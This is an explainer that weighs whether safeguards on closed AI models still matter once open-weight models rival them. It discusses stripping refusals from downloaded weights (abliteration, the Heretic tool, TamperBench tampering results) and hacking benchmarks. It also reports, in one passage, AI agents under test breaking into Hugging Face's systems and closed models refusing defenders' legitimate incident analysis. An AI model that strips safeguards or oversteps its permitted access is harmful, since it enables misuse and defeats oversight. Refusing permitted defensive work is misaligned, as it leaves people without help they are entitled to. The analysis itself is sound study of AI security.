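# Are safeguards on closed AI models futile once open models match them?

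## Closed models, open-weight models and their safeguards

Large language models are AI systems that write text and computer code in response to users' requests. The most capable are closed models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and sell access to. These companies try to stop customers from getting help with serious crimes, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. They screen requests, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and train the models to refuse. Other developers release capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Critics conclude that safeguards on closed models do little good, because a person turned away by one model can use another. How far they are right depends partly on what the safeguards are and which of them a downloaded model keeps.

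### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. They hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the file of weights and powerful enough computers can run the model. A developer's control over the model's use therefore depends on who has the file.

Users reach a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. They type requests into an app or send them from other software through an API (a connection between programs). Because the model runs on the provider's computers, the provider can filter and log requests, replace the model with a corrected version, and withdraw access from one customer or from everybody.

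An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter on their own hardware. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, drew the contrast in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, an explainer of October 2026. He compared a model to a helper: some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others let you take it home and do what you like with it. (Open source is a separate matter. It refers to publishing a model's source code, and a model can be open-weight without it.)

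Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier one. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

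A developer can offer the same model through its own service and as downloadable weights. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched its largest model in *Kimi K3* (2026), offering it through its own apps and API and promising to publish the weights later the same month. Moonshot can filter and log use of K3 on its own service, but not on other people's machines.

Closed models can also be tampered with to some extent. Some providers let customers retrain a model through their service, and researchers have weakened safeguards this way. But the provider still runs the retraining, so it can inspect the data or refuse the job.

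### The layers of protection on a closed model

Companies have strengthened safeguards as their models have improved. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added protections to models they released in 2025, after pre-release tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The details differ between companies, but the main layers of protection are similar.

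The first is refusal training. Workers show the model which requests to decline and how, and training adjusts its weights accordingly. NPR reported in May 2026, in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, that some harmful requests still get through and that users complain about models refusing innocent ones. A determined user can also look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to answer what it was trained to refuse.

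The second layer consists of classifiers, separate models that check a request before the main model answers it, or check the answer before the user sees it, and block what they flag as dangerous. A jailbreak that works on the main model may still fail against the classifier.

Both of these layers can assess an exchange as it happens. Monitoring across conversations is meant to catch what a single exchange does not reveal, such as a user who spreads a dangerous project over many questions that each look harmless. This monitoring depends on the provider's logs.

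Providers also use identity checks to establish who is behind an account, a practice borrowed from banking, where it is called "know your customer". They can apply stricter checks to customers who want access to sensitive capabilities.

The last layer of safeguards is to ban the account and, in some cases, report it to the authorities. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It said it had banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News attributed the discovery partly to Anthropic running Claude as a closed system.

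Most of this disappears when a user downloads the weights, for a simple reason: only refusal training is in the file.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | When a user runs the downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Present at first, but the user can remove it |
| Classifiers | In software around the model | The user can leave them out or switch them off |
| Monitoring across conversations | In the provider's logs | Absent, because the developer sees no requests |
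| Identity checks | At the provider's sign-up | Absent, because the user needs no account |
| Account bans | On the provider's service | Absent, because there is no account to close |

Developers of open-weight models often publish classifiers alongside the weights. Casper and colleagues consider these classifiers valuable for people who want a safe product but trivial for anyone else to disable.

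Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that remains when the weights are released. The model never learns the material, so there is no refusal to remove. Results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another in which one version of the method did not work on gpt-oss. They doubt that entire fields of knowledge can be filtered as neatly where the harmful and the useful overlap, as attack and defence do in computer security. They also expect that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard inside an open-weight model, so developers can only hope to make misuse take more time, money and skill and carry more risk.

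### How accessible unguarded versions have become

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the safeguards on 21 open-weight models withstand tampering. The University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, led the study. The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and searched many settings for the most damaging version of each. They then gave the altered models harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

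The team also counted an altered model only if it lost no more than a tenth of its score on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. Crude tampering can leave a model that agrees to every request but can do little. When the team dropped the condition, one of the 21 models fell from 59% to 18% on that test.

At least one kind of tampering pushed each of the 21 models above 0.74 on the harmfulness scale while leaving its abilities largely intact. Five of the models were variants that other researchers had hardened against tampering, and these did little better. The hardening method that limited the damage most also lowered the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to about 18%, before anyone had attacked it. No defence withstood the attacks at full strength, but some held up better against a deliberately weakened attack, which suggests that they could stop a careless attempt.

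The University of Waterloo overstated the matter when it described the 21 models as leading in *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The largest has 8 billion parameters (another word for weights), and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. The team's preliminary trials on two bigger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave harmfulness scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone did not protect them. But the scores measure willingness and plausibility, and a small model may answer a question about weapons fluently but incorrectly. The study did not test whether the answers would give anyone uplift, meaning an increase in what an attacker can achieve over working without the model.

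Most people who want an unguarded model don't need to alter one themselves, because others have already published models altered to stop refusing requests. These are usually called "abliterated", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". Hugging Face listed about 600 of them in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026, according to WXXI News. By October 2026, a search for the word returned more than 8,000, according to CBS News. Several listings can derive from the same original model, and the totals don't show how many people use the models or for what.

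Download counts come closer to measuring use, but the best-known figure comes from Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a free program that automates the removal of safeguards. He told the Financial Times, in a report The Irish Times published in May 2026 as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. Nobody has published an independent check, and one person can download many models or the same one repeatedly. The newspaper's reporters used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. Google, whose Gemma models Weidmann had also altered, called this method of removing safeguards, known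 as abliteration, a known technical challenge for all open models.

Websites that host these files could take them down. Hugging Face can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes, which would make copies harder to find. Weidmann told NPR that he was already working to keep his own tool available if platforms began removing abliterated models.

Hardware is a firmer obstacle, at least for the strongest models. A small model runs on an ordinary laptop, but Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, as Willison (2026) noted on his blog, and Moonshot AI recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that data centres use for AI. Few individuals own that much hardware, but they may not need to, because businesses have begun to rent out models without safeguards. In September 2026 Abliteration.ai started selling access, through a web browser or an API, to open-weight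 models with their safeguards removed, including a version of GLM-5.3, one of the stronger open-weight models at the time. The company presents the service as a tool for testing computer defences. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, it had not yet put robust identity checks in place. A service like this could log requests and ban customers, much as the provider of a closed model does, but the company running it decides whether to do so, and the model's original developer has no say.

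### July 2026

The question became more pressing in the summer of 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the full weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). By Moonshot's own account, K3 still trailed the best closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it came close enough on many tests to alarm their makers' investors and officials in Washington, where the Trump administration was weighing action against Chinese developers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* covered the industry's response to K3's debut. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July, urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. The signatories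 conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argued against prohibition because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models and also publish open-weight ones, held back at first and then signed. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open weights or to monitor their use. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 names.

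## The futility argument and its premises

The futility argument is about whether the makers of closed models achieve anything by guarding them, whereas the open letter of July 2026 was about whether governments should restrict open-weight models. Suppose someone asks a closed model for help breaking into a company's network, and it refuses. The person then downloads an open-weight model that is just as good at the task, in a version that refuses nothing, and gets the help there. The company suffers the same break-in as if the closed model had answered. If every attacker can do this, refusals prevent no break-ins and only hinder honest customers.

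The argument is most defensible when it is narrow. In that form it applies to one kind of harm at a time, and only once an unguarded open-weight model gives as much help with that harm as the closed model does. It is compatible with safeguards having worked before then. It also does not depend on jailbreaks. If the argument is right, a classifier that caught every dangerous request would be as futile as one that missed some, because everyone it stopped would use the open model instead.

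### Who makes the argument

Few people state the futility argument in full. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, comes closest. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked American commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026), from a Chinese state news service, quoted Sacks as saying in response to the incident that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He complained that the guardrails had hampered defenders and made American companies less competitive. He didn't claim that guardrails stop no attackers, but "no reason" suggests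 he thinks any benefit from stopping them is too small to matter.

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, quoted Sacks with approval in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026). But Ng also wrote that guardrails "do have a place", and that models should refuse requests for clearly criminal acts or for detailed directions for hurting people. He also believed that open-weight models had almost caught up with closed ones, so he can't have thought parity makes every refusal pointless.

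In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Raffi Krikorian (2026), the chief technology officer of Mozilla, answers Dario Amodei's warning that nobody can revoke access to a model once its weights are public. Krikorian argues that a company can only ever revoke the access of its own customers, and that the attackers Amodei fears "were never customers". This is a defence of open weights, but it also implies that safeguards on closed models can't stop people who never use the service. The claim isn't true of all dangerous users, since the accounts that Anthropic banned in September 2026, over work that could support biological weapons, belonged to people who had signed up for Claude.

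Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a more cautious claim to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026), a Scientific American article. He argued that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious people elsewhere. His claim was about limits on access to powerful AI in general, and it allows that restrictions could stop some people.

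The futility argument differs from an older argument that can look like its source. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment, reads like an ordinary email. The malicious part is the web page or file, which the attacker need never show the model. To be sure of refusing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails.

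This limits what safeguards can do even if no open-weight models exist. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse should mainly sit outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output, as email scanners do. They suggested that open and closed release might then differ little in safety. But they also wrote that training models to refuse is not "useless", and that closed models may have an advantage, since providers can look back through users' queries and the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter people. A reply shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepted much of this but objected to ruling out model-level protections altogether.

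### Four premises

The full argument needs four premises:

1. For the harm in question, an open-weight model is as useful to an attacker as the closed model.
2. Attackers can obtain that open-weight model and run it without safeguards.
3. Attackers whom the closed model turns away switch to the open-weight one, at negligible cost.
4. Safeguards on the closed model do nothing except deny attackers its capability.

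The words "for the harm in question" matter because models are better at some tasks than others. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that when Kimi K3 came out, Sacks pointed to its first place on the Frontend Code Arena. Front-end code produces the part of a website or app that users see and click on. A model can lead at writing it and still trail at planning a break-in or troubleshooting work with viruses, and an overall ranking would not show this.

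The premise about access combines two claims, that attackers can remove the safeguards and that they can run the resulting model. The first is hard to dispute. Justin Cappos told CBS News that safeguards on a downloaded model are "effectively meaningless", and the tampering experiments on 21 smaller models support his claim. The second depends on the model's size, since the largest models need hardware that most attackers would have to rent.

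Whether an attacker switches to another model depends more on the attacker than on the models. The attacker has to know that a suitable alternative exists, find it, learn to use it and perhaps pay for it. A professional criminal may be able to do this in an afternoon. *The safety penalty* (2026), from Talos, the security research arm of the American company Cisco, asserts that state-sponsored hackers "simply moved" to models they run themselves after companies banned them. Even if that is true of state-sponsored hackers, it may not be true of an angry teenager.

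The fourth premise, which people who make the argument seldom state, is that safeguards prevent harm only by blocking requests. But a provider that blocks a request also learns that someone made it, and may investigate, close the account or call the police. If any of this prevents harm, safeguards can be worth something even when every blocked attacker quickly finds an equally good model.

Safeguards prevent no harm only if all four premises are completely true. If one is slightly false, safeguards prevent a little harm, and if one is badly false, they may prevent a lot.

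### Three conclusions

People who call safeguards futile may mean that safeguards prevent no harm, that they prevent less than they used to, or that they have drawbacks that outweigh the harm they prevent. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A critic has to establish all four premises to show that safeguards on closed models prevent nothing. Showing that they prevent less than before requires only that some attackers now get from open-weight models what they could once get only from closed ones. A company could accept this weaker claim and leave its safeguards unchanged, since they may still stop other attackers.

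The claim that safeguards aren't worth having is separate from both. Safeguards could stop hundreds of petty frauds a year and still not be worth having if they also stopped thousands of security staff from doing their jobs. Preventing a single epidemic, however, could justify safeguards that stopped almost nothing else. A critic who says safeguards aren't worth it has to weigh the harms they prevent against the problems they cause, and showing that attackers have alternatives addresses only part of that comparison.

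Many of the complaints that followed the Hugging Face incident were about the burden on defenders. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting research fellow at King's College London, said that restricting defenders while attackers keep capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". Cisco Talos argued that the friction was acceptable for defenders while closed models were far ahead, but that they increasingly put up with it "without getting a capability edge in return". This argument compares what customers lose through refusals with what they gain from a better model. It leaves out the people whom safeguards may protect, most of whom are not customers.

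A finding that safeguards are too burdensome would also not mean that companies should drop them. In the same CNA report, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, proposed changing who gets access to which capabilities, so that verified defenders would no longer get the same refusals as unverified users.

### Weakest links, weaker links and best shots

The futility argument rests on the intuition that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Economists have worked out what follows when this is literally true by studying public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay. Economists usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount can depend on contributions in other ways.

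Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, a group gets only as much protection as its smallest contribution provides. His example was a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. If one dyke is four metres high and another is one metre, the sea comes in over the lower one, and the island has one metre of protection. Raising the four-metre dyke to eight metres adds no protection. The futility argument treats closed models as the high dykes and unguarded open-weight models as the low one.

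His best-shot rule, X = max(x₁, x₂, …), is the reverse, because only the largest contribution counts. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates the difference with a city under siege. A single wall of uneven height protects the city only as well as its lowest point, but if there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. Some work on AI security is closer to the best-shot case. When one company finds a flaw in a widely used program and the program's makers fix it, everyone who installs the fix is safer, however little other companies did. Attackers also face a best-shot problem, since they need only the most useful of the models they can get, and this is why one unguarded model can matter so much.

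The rules also give people different reasons to contribute. Hirshleifer showed that, compared with the ordinary sum, groups tend to fall less far short of the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule and further short under the best-shot rule. On the island, nobody can leave the work to a neighbour, because a gap in one person's dyke floods that person too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* by having people play games under each rule, and the results strongly confirmed them.

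Under the weakest-link rule, nobody has a reason to build a dyke higher than the lowest one. In Varian's version, the person who gains least from protection relative to its cost sets the level for everyone, and the others do no more than match it. If that person builds nothing, the others have no reason to build either. The futility argument applies the same reasoning to AI, claiming that a closed developer who pays for safeguards protects nobody if an equally capable open model lacks them.

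Another remedy is to require more effort from those who do the least. Varian finds that, under the weakest-link rule, the law can bring everyone up to the best level of effort by setting a standard of care and making those who fall below it pay for the damage. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), an issue of his widely read AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open-weight model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. Sacks and Mowshowitz could agree that an unguarded model undermines the safeguards on others and still want opposite things, since Sacks would relax the restrictions on closed models and Mowshowitz would accept restrictions on open ones. But many developers of open models are abroad. Krikorian notes that most developers of the strongest open-weight models are outside Washington's reach, and no later law can recall weights that people have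 already copied.

All this assumes that the lowest contribution decides everything. Richard Cornes relaxed the assumption in 1993, in an article on what he called dyke maintenance, and economists now speak of "weaker-link" goods. In these, small contributions count for more than large ones, but every contribution still counts. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, describe the whole family with one formula:

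G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

Here G is the protection everyone gets, g₁, g₂ and so on are the contributions, and the βs are weights. The number ρ (rho) controls how much a low contribution lowers the total. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ falls below 1, low contributions matter more, and in the limit only the lowest matters, which is Hirshleifer's weakest link. As ρ rises above 1, high contributions matter more, and in the limit only the highest matters.

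For example, if two dykes are one and four metres high and each has a weight of one half, protection is 1 under the strict weakest-link rule and 1.6 with ρ at −1. Raising the higher dyke to eight metres would add nothing under the strict rule. With ρ at −1, it lifts protection slightly, to about 1.8, while raising the lower dyke to two metres lifts it more, to about 2.7.

The case is harder when one contribution is zero. For any negative ρ, Cornes and Hartley then set G, the level of protection, at zero, however large the other contributions are. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the other contributions still provide some protection. With ρ at one half, dykes of zero and four metres give a protection of 1, and dykes of zero and eight metres give 2. So a critic can accept the weaker-link model and still argue that an unguarded open-weight model destroys the protection entirely, provided that its contribution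 is zero.

Calling closed models a weakest-link problem, like a dyke with a gap, assumes that attackers switch freely to whichever model is least protected. That is doubtful, because even a model with no safeguards takes effort to find and run, and it lacks the polished tools that come with a commercial service. Water presses on every metre of a dyke at once and flows through any gap, whereas an attacker has to look for one. The futility argument therefore needs evidence that attackers switch freely.

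### Two gates and two houses

In the futility argument, a safeguard on a closed model is like a lock on one gate of a sheep field whose other gate is open. The lock doesn't protect the sheep from a thief who knows about the open gate, can easily walk to it and has no reason to fear being seen at the locked one. Locking a house is different, even if the house next door is open. A burglar who fails at the locked house may well rob the neighbour's, but the locked house keeps its contents, and the neighbour's might have been robbed anyway.

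Whether the metaphor of one field with several gates fits depends on the harm. It fits a biological attack, because if two models give an attacker the same help, guarding only one leaves the public as exposed as before. It also fits a break-in at a hospital, since an intruder could get help from any capable model to attack the same network. For the harms that worry governments most, the metaphor therefore favours the critics, as long as the open model gives attackers as much help as the closed one could and is as easy to access.

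Safeguards on a closed model are more useful when it has abilities that no open-weight model can match yet, because someone who switches to an open model to avoid them gets less capable help. They are also more useful when the people at risk are the provider's own customers. When OpenAI withdrew the over-flattering version of GPT-4o, it protected people who were using ChatGPT for ordinary reasons and had not gone looking for a model with that fault. For harms like these, unguarded models elsewhere matter much less, because the person in danger is not trying to get past the safeguard.

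People can also be protected without changing the safeguards on either open or closed models, by adding a separate defence. Brooks (2000), in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, raised this objection to Hirshleifer's island. He imagined a square island split equally between two owners. An owner can build a dyke along their own coast, which is two side-lengths long, and rely on the neighbour to do the same. Or the owner can add a third side-length along the boundary between the properties and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. This costs half as much again, but the lowest dyke on the island no longer determines how safe everyone is.

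Defences at the target work regardless of what produced the attack. An email scanner catches a phishing message whether a closed model, an open-weight model or a person wrote it, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor favour such defences. They are easier to build against some harms than others. A bank can protect its own network, but it is much harder for a person to protect themselves against an infectious disease. Those who have to add defences are also often the least able to pay for them.

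### The argument in numbers

A simple numerical model shows how much the futility argument depends on each premise. The model and its numbers were made up for this reference as an illustration.

Suppose people begin N attempts to cause some harm on the closed model. Safeguards block a share b of these attempts. People continue a share s of the blocked attempts on the open-weight model and abandon the rest. An attempt succeeds with probability p_c if the closed model helps without restriction, and with probability p_o if the open-weight model helps.

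Without safeguards, N × p_c attempts would succeed. With safeguards, two groups still succeed. Some attempts get past the safeguards, which gives N × (1 − b) × p_c successes. Others fail on the closed model but succeed on the open-weight one, which gives N × b × s × p_o. Subtracting both from N × p_c leaves:

Successes prevented = N × b × (p_c − s × p_o)

Suppose there are N = 1,000 attempts, safeguards block a fraction b = 0.8 of them, and attempts using the closed model succeed with probability p_c = 0.10. Without safeguards, 100 attempts would succeed. With safeguards, 800 attempts are blocked, and 20 of the remaining 200 succeed regardless of which open-weight models are available. If blocked users had no open-weight model to turn to, safeguards would prevent the other 80 successes.

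| What blocked attackers do | s | p_o | Successes after switching | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All switch to an equally useful model | 1 | 0.10 | 80 | 0 |
| 70% switch to an equally useful model | 0.7 | 0.10 | 56 | 24 |
| 70% switch to a less useful model | 0.7 | 0.06 | About 34 | About 46 |

In the top row, all the premises of the futility argument hold, and safeguards turn away 800 attempts without changing the number of successful attacks. In the middle row, the models are still equal, but three in ten blocked attackers give up, so safeguards prevent 24 successes, or 30% of what they would prevent if no open-weight model existed. In the bottom row, the open-weight model is also less helpful, and safeguards prevent more than half of that total. The last two rows support the claim that safeguards prevent less than before, but not that they prevent nothing.

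Safeguards prevent nothing only if s × p_o equals p_c. If the two models are equally useful, this requires every blocked attacker to switch. Obstacles almost always deter someone, so the strict claim is easy to refute. But the refutation may not matter much, because a critic can still make the nearly as strong claim that safeguards prevent very little. If 95% of blocked attackers switch to an equally useful model, for example, safeguards prevent only four of the 80 successes that would otherwise occur.

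The result can also be negative. If the open-weight model were better for the task, with p_o at 0.12, and 90% of blocked attackers switched to it, there would be about six more successes than with no safeguards, because the refusals would have pushed attackers towards a better tool.

The effect of safeguards depends on which attackers switch to an open-weight model as well as how many. The people who give up after a refusal are probably not typical, and applying the average success rate to them can understate the critics' case. Suppose the 240 who give up in the middle row are the least committed and would have succeeded only 2% of the time. For the average across all 800 to remain 10%, the 560 who switch must have a success rate of about 13%. If the open-weight model serves each of them exactly as well as the closed one would have, safeguards prevent only the successes the 240 would have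 had, which is about five instead of 24. p_o can therefore be higher than p_c even when the two models are equally useful to every individual, because the people who switch are more capable than the people who quit.

The formula covers only attempts that begin on the closed model, so it excludes Krikorian's attackers, who never become customers. If most serious attackers are like that, N is small and safeguards can't prevent much even when they work perfectly. The formula also leaves out people who avoid the closed model because they expect it to refuse or report them, and people who respond to a refusal by trying another closed service, a search engine or a knowledgeable friend. It assumes that an attacker who gets past the safeguards receives the model's full help, although avoiding them may take time and make the answers worse.

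The formula also omits time, so an attacker who has to wait six months for an equivalent open-weight model counts the same as one who switches the same evening, even if the victims used that time to repair the weakness. It assumes that safeguards only deny capability, and therefore excludes the benefit of an arrest that follows a blocked request.

Finally, it treats every success as equal and ignores the safeguards' drawbacks. Preventing 24 frauds of $1,000 each saves $24,000, which would not justify much inconvenience to millions of honest customers. Preventing one engineered epidemic would justify a great deal of it. A company could therefore reasonably drop its safeguards against the frauds and keep those against the epidemic, even if open-weight models had weakened both equally.

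## What counts as an equivalent open model

The first premise is that an open-weight model is as useful to an attacker as the closed one. Evidence for it usually comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Models with similar scores on general benchmarks can still differ widely at a dangerous task. Even models that perform similarly at that task may not help a particular attacker equally, because not every attacker can make up for a model's weaknesses.

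GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government body that tests AI models. It compared GLM-5.2's percentage scores with those of several closed models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations.

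| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| School mathematics problems (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

The two models score almost the same on science and mathematics, partly because both are so close to full marks that the tests can barely separate them. Their scores are far apart on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can write exploits, or code that turns a flaw in a program into a working attack. The model receives a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Judging the two models equivalent from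 their science scores would therefore be badly wrong about their ability to write exploits.

Who does the measuring also matters. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private so that developers couldn't train their models on it.

A general score can understate or overstate how far open models trail closed ones in a specific skill such as hacking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, further behind on Epoch's separate hacking index. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2,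 whose overall ability matched that of a closed model from six months earlier and whose hacking ability matched that of one from four months earlier.

### Thresholds and rankings

A model is dangerous once it reaches the capability threshold, the level of ability at which it materially helps with a particular serious harm, even if other models are better. What a closed model's safeguards can achieve depends on where the closed and open models are relative to that threshold.

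If neither model has reached the threshold, safeguards prevent little harm, because even a model without them wouldn't help an attacker much. Safeguards are most useful when only the closed model has reached it, since no open-weight model offers comparable help. Once both have reached it, the futility argument has force, because safeguards can then prevent harm only if attackers fail to switch to the open model or if the provider learns something useful from their attempts.

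The size of the gap between two models doesn't determine which of these applies. Suppose a model must score at least 50 on a test to be able to carry out some attack. Models scoring 90 and 60 can both do it despite the large gap between them, but if two models score 52 and 48, only the first can.

One simulated attack went through all three situations during 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a practice network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Kimi K3 did it in July, in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

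The most capable closed models had succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, so K3 was much less reliable. That matters less if an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), about the same as a single attempt with the best closed models. This calculation is rough because ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely. It also assumes that failures don't hurt the attacker. In the simulation, nobody was watching and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, but in a real company an early failure might alert the defenders. The simulated network was also weakly defended, and its builders had planted a route through it.

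By December, closed models had passed a harder test, AISI's Zero Energy range, which imitates the network of a well-secured research company and has no attack route planted by its designers. AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the range had no human defenders. A mistake in the range's set-up also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

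AISI reported results only for OpenAI's models. But GLM-5.3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits even in Z.ai's own tests, so it would probably have failed on Zero Energy as well. This kind of attack seems to belong to the frontier increment, the set of things that the best closed models can do and no open-weight model can yet do. People blocked by a safeguard from carrying out such an attack can't complete it by downloading a model instead.

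### How far open models trail at hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most detailed comparison of open and closed models at hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It matched each one with the closed models that performed most like it and counted the months between their release dates. The two open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

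The gap was smaller on short tasks than on long ones. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, some within reach of a technically minded beginner and others that typically require ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older at every level of difficulty, and V4-Pro matched one five months older.

On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It ended up about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models at hacking even then. AISI treats long simulations like this one as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

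The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts only help with attacks that V4-Pro sometimes completes.

AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them. But it matched them to closed models from February 2026 or earlier, and warned that the results don't predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Measuring the lag in months helps defenders, who can prepare during it, but is an awkward way to test the futility argument, because a model may improve only slightly in four months or may cross a threshold.

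The joint test of Kimi K3 came closer to measuring a threshold. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, which scored 24% this time. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The benchmark awards points for partial progress, such as making the browser crash. Its highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 reached that level on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. K3's 32% score therefore greatly overstates its value to an attacker who needs complete control of a browser.

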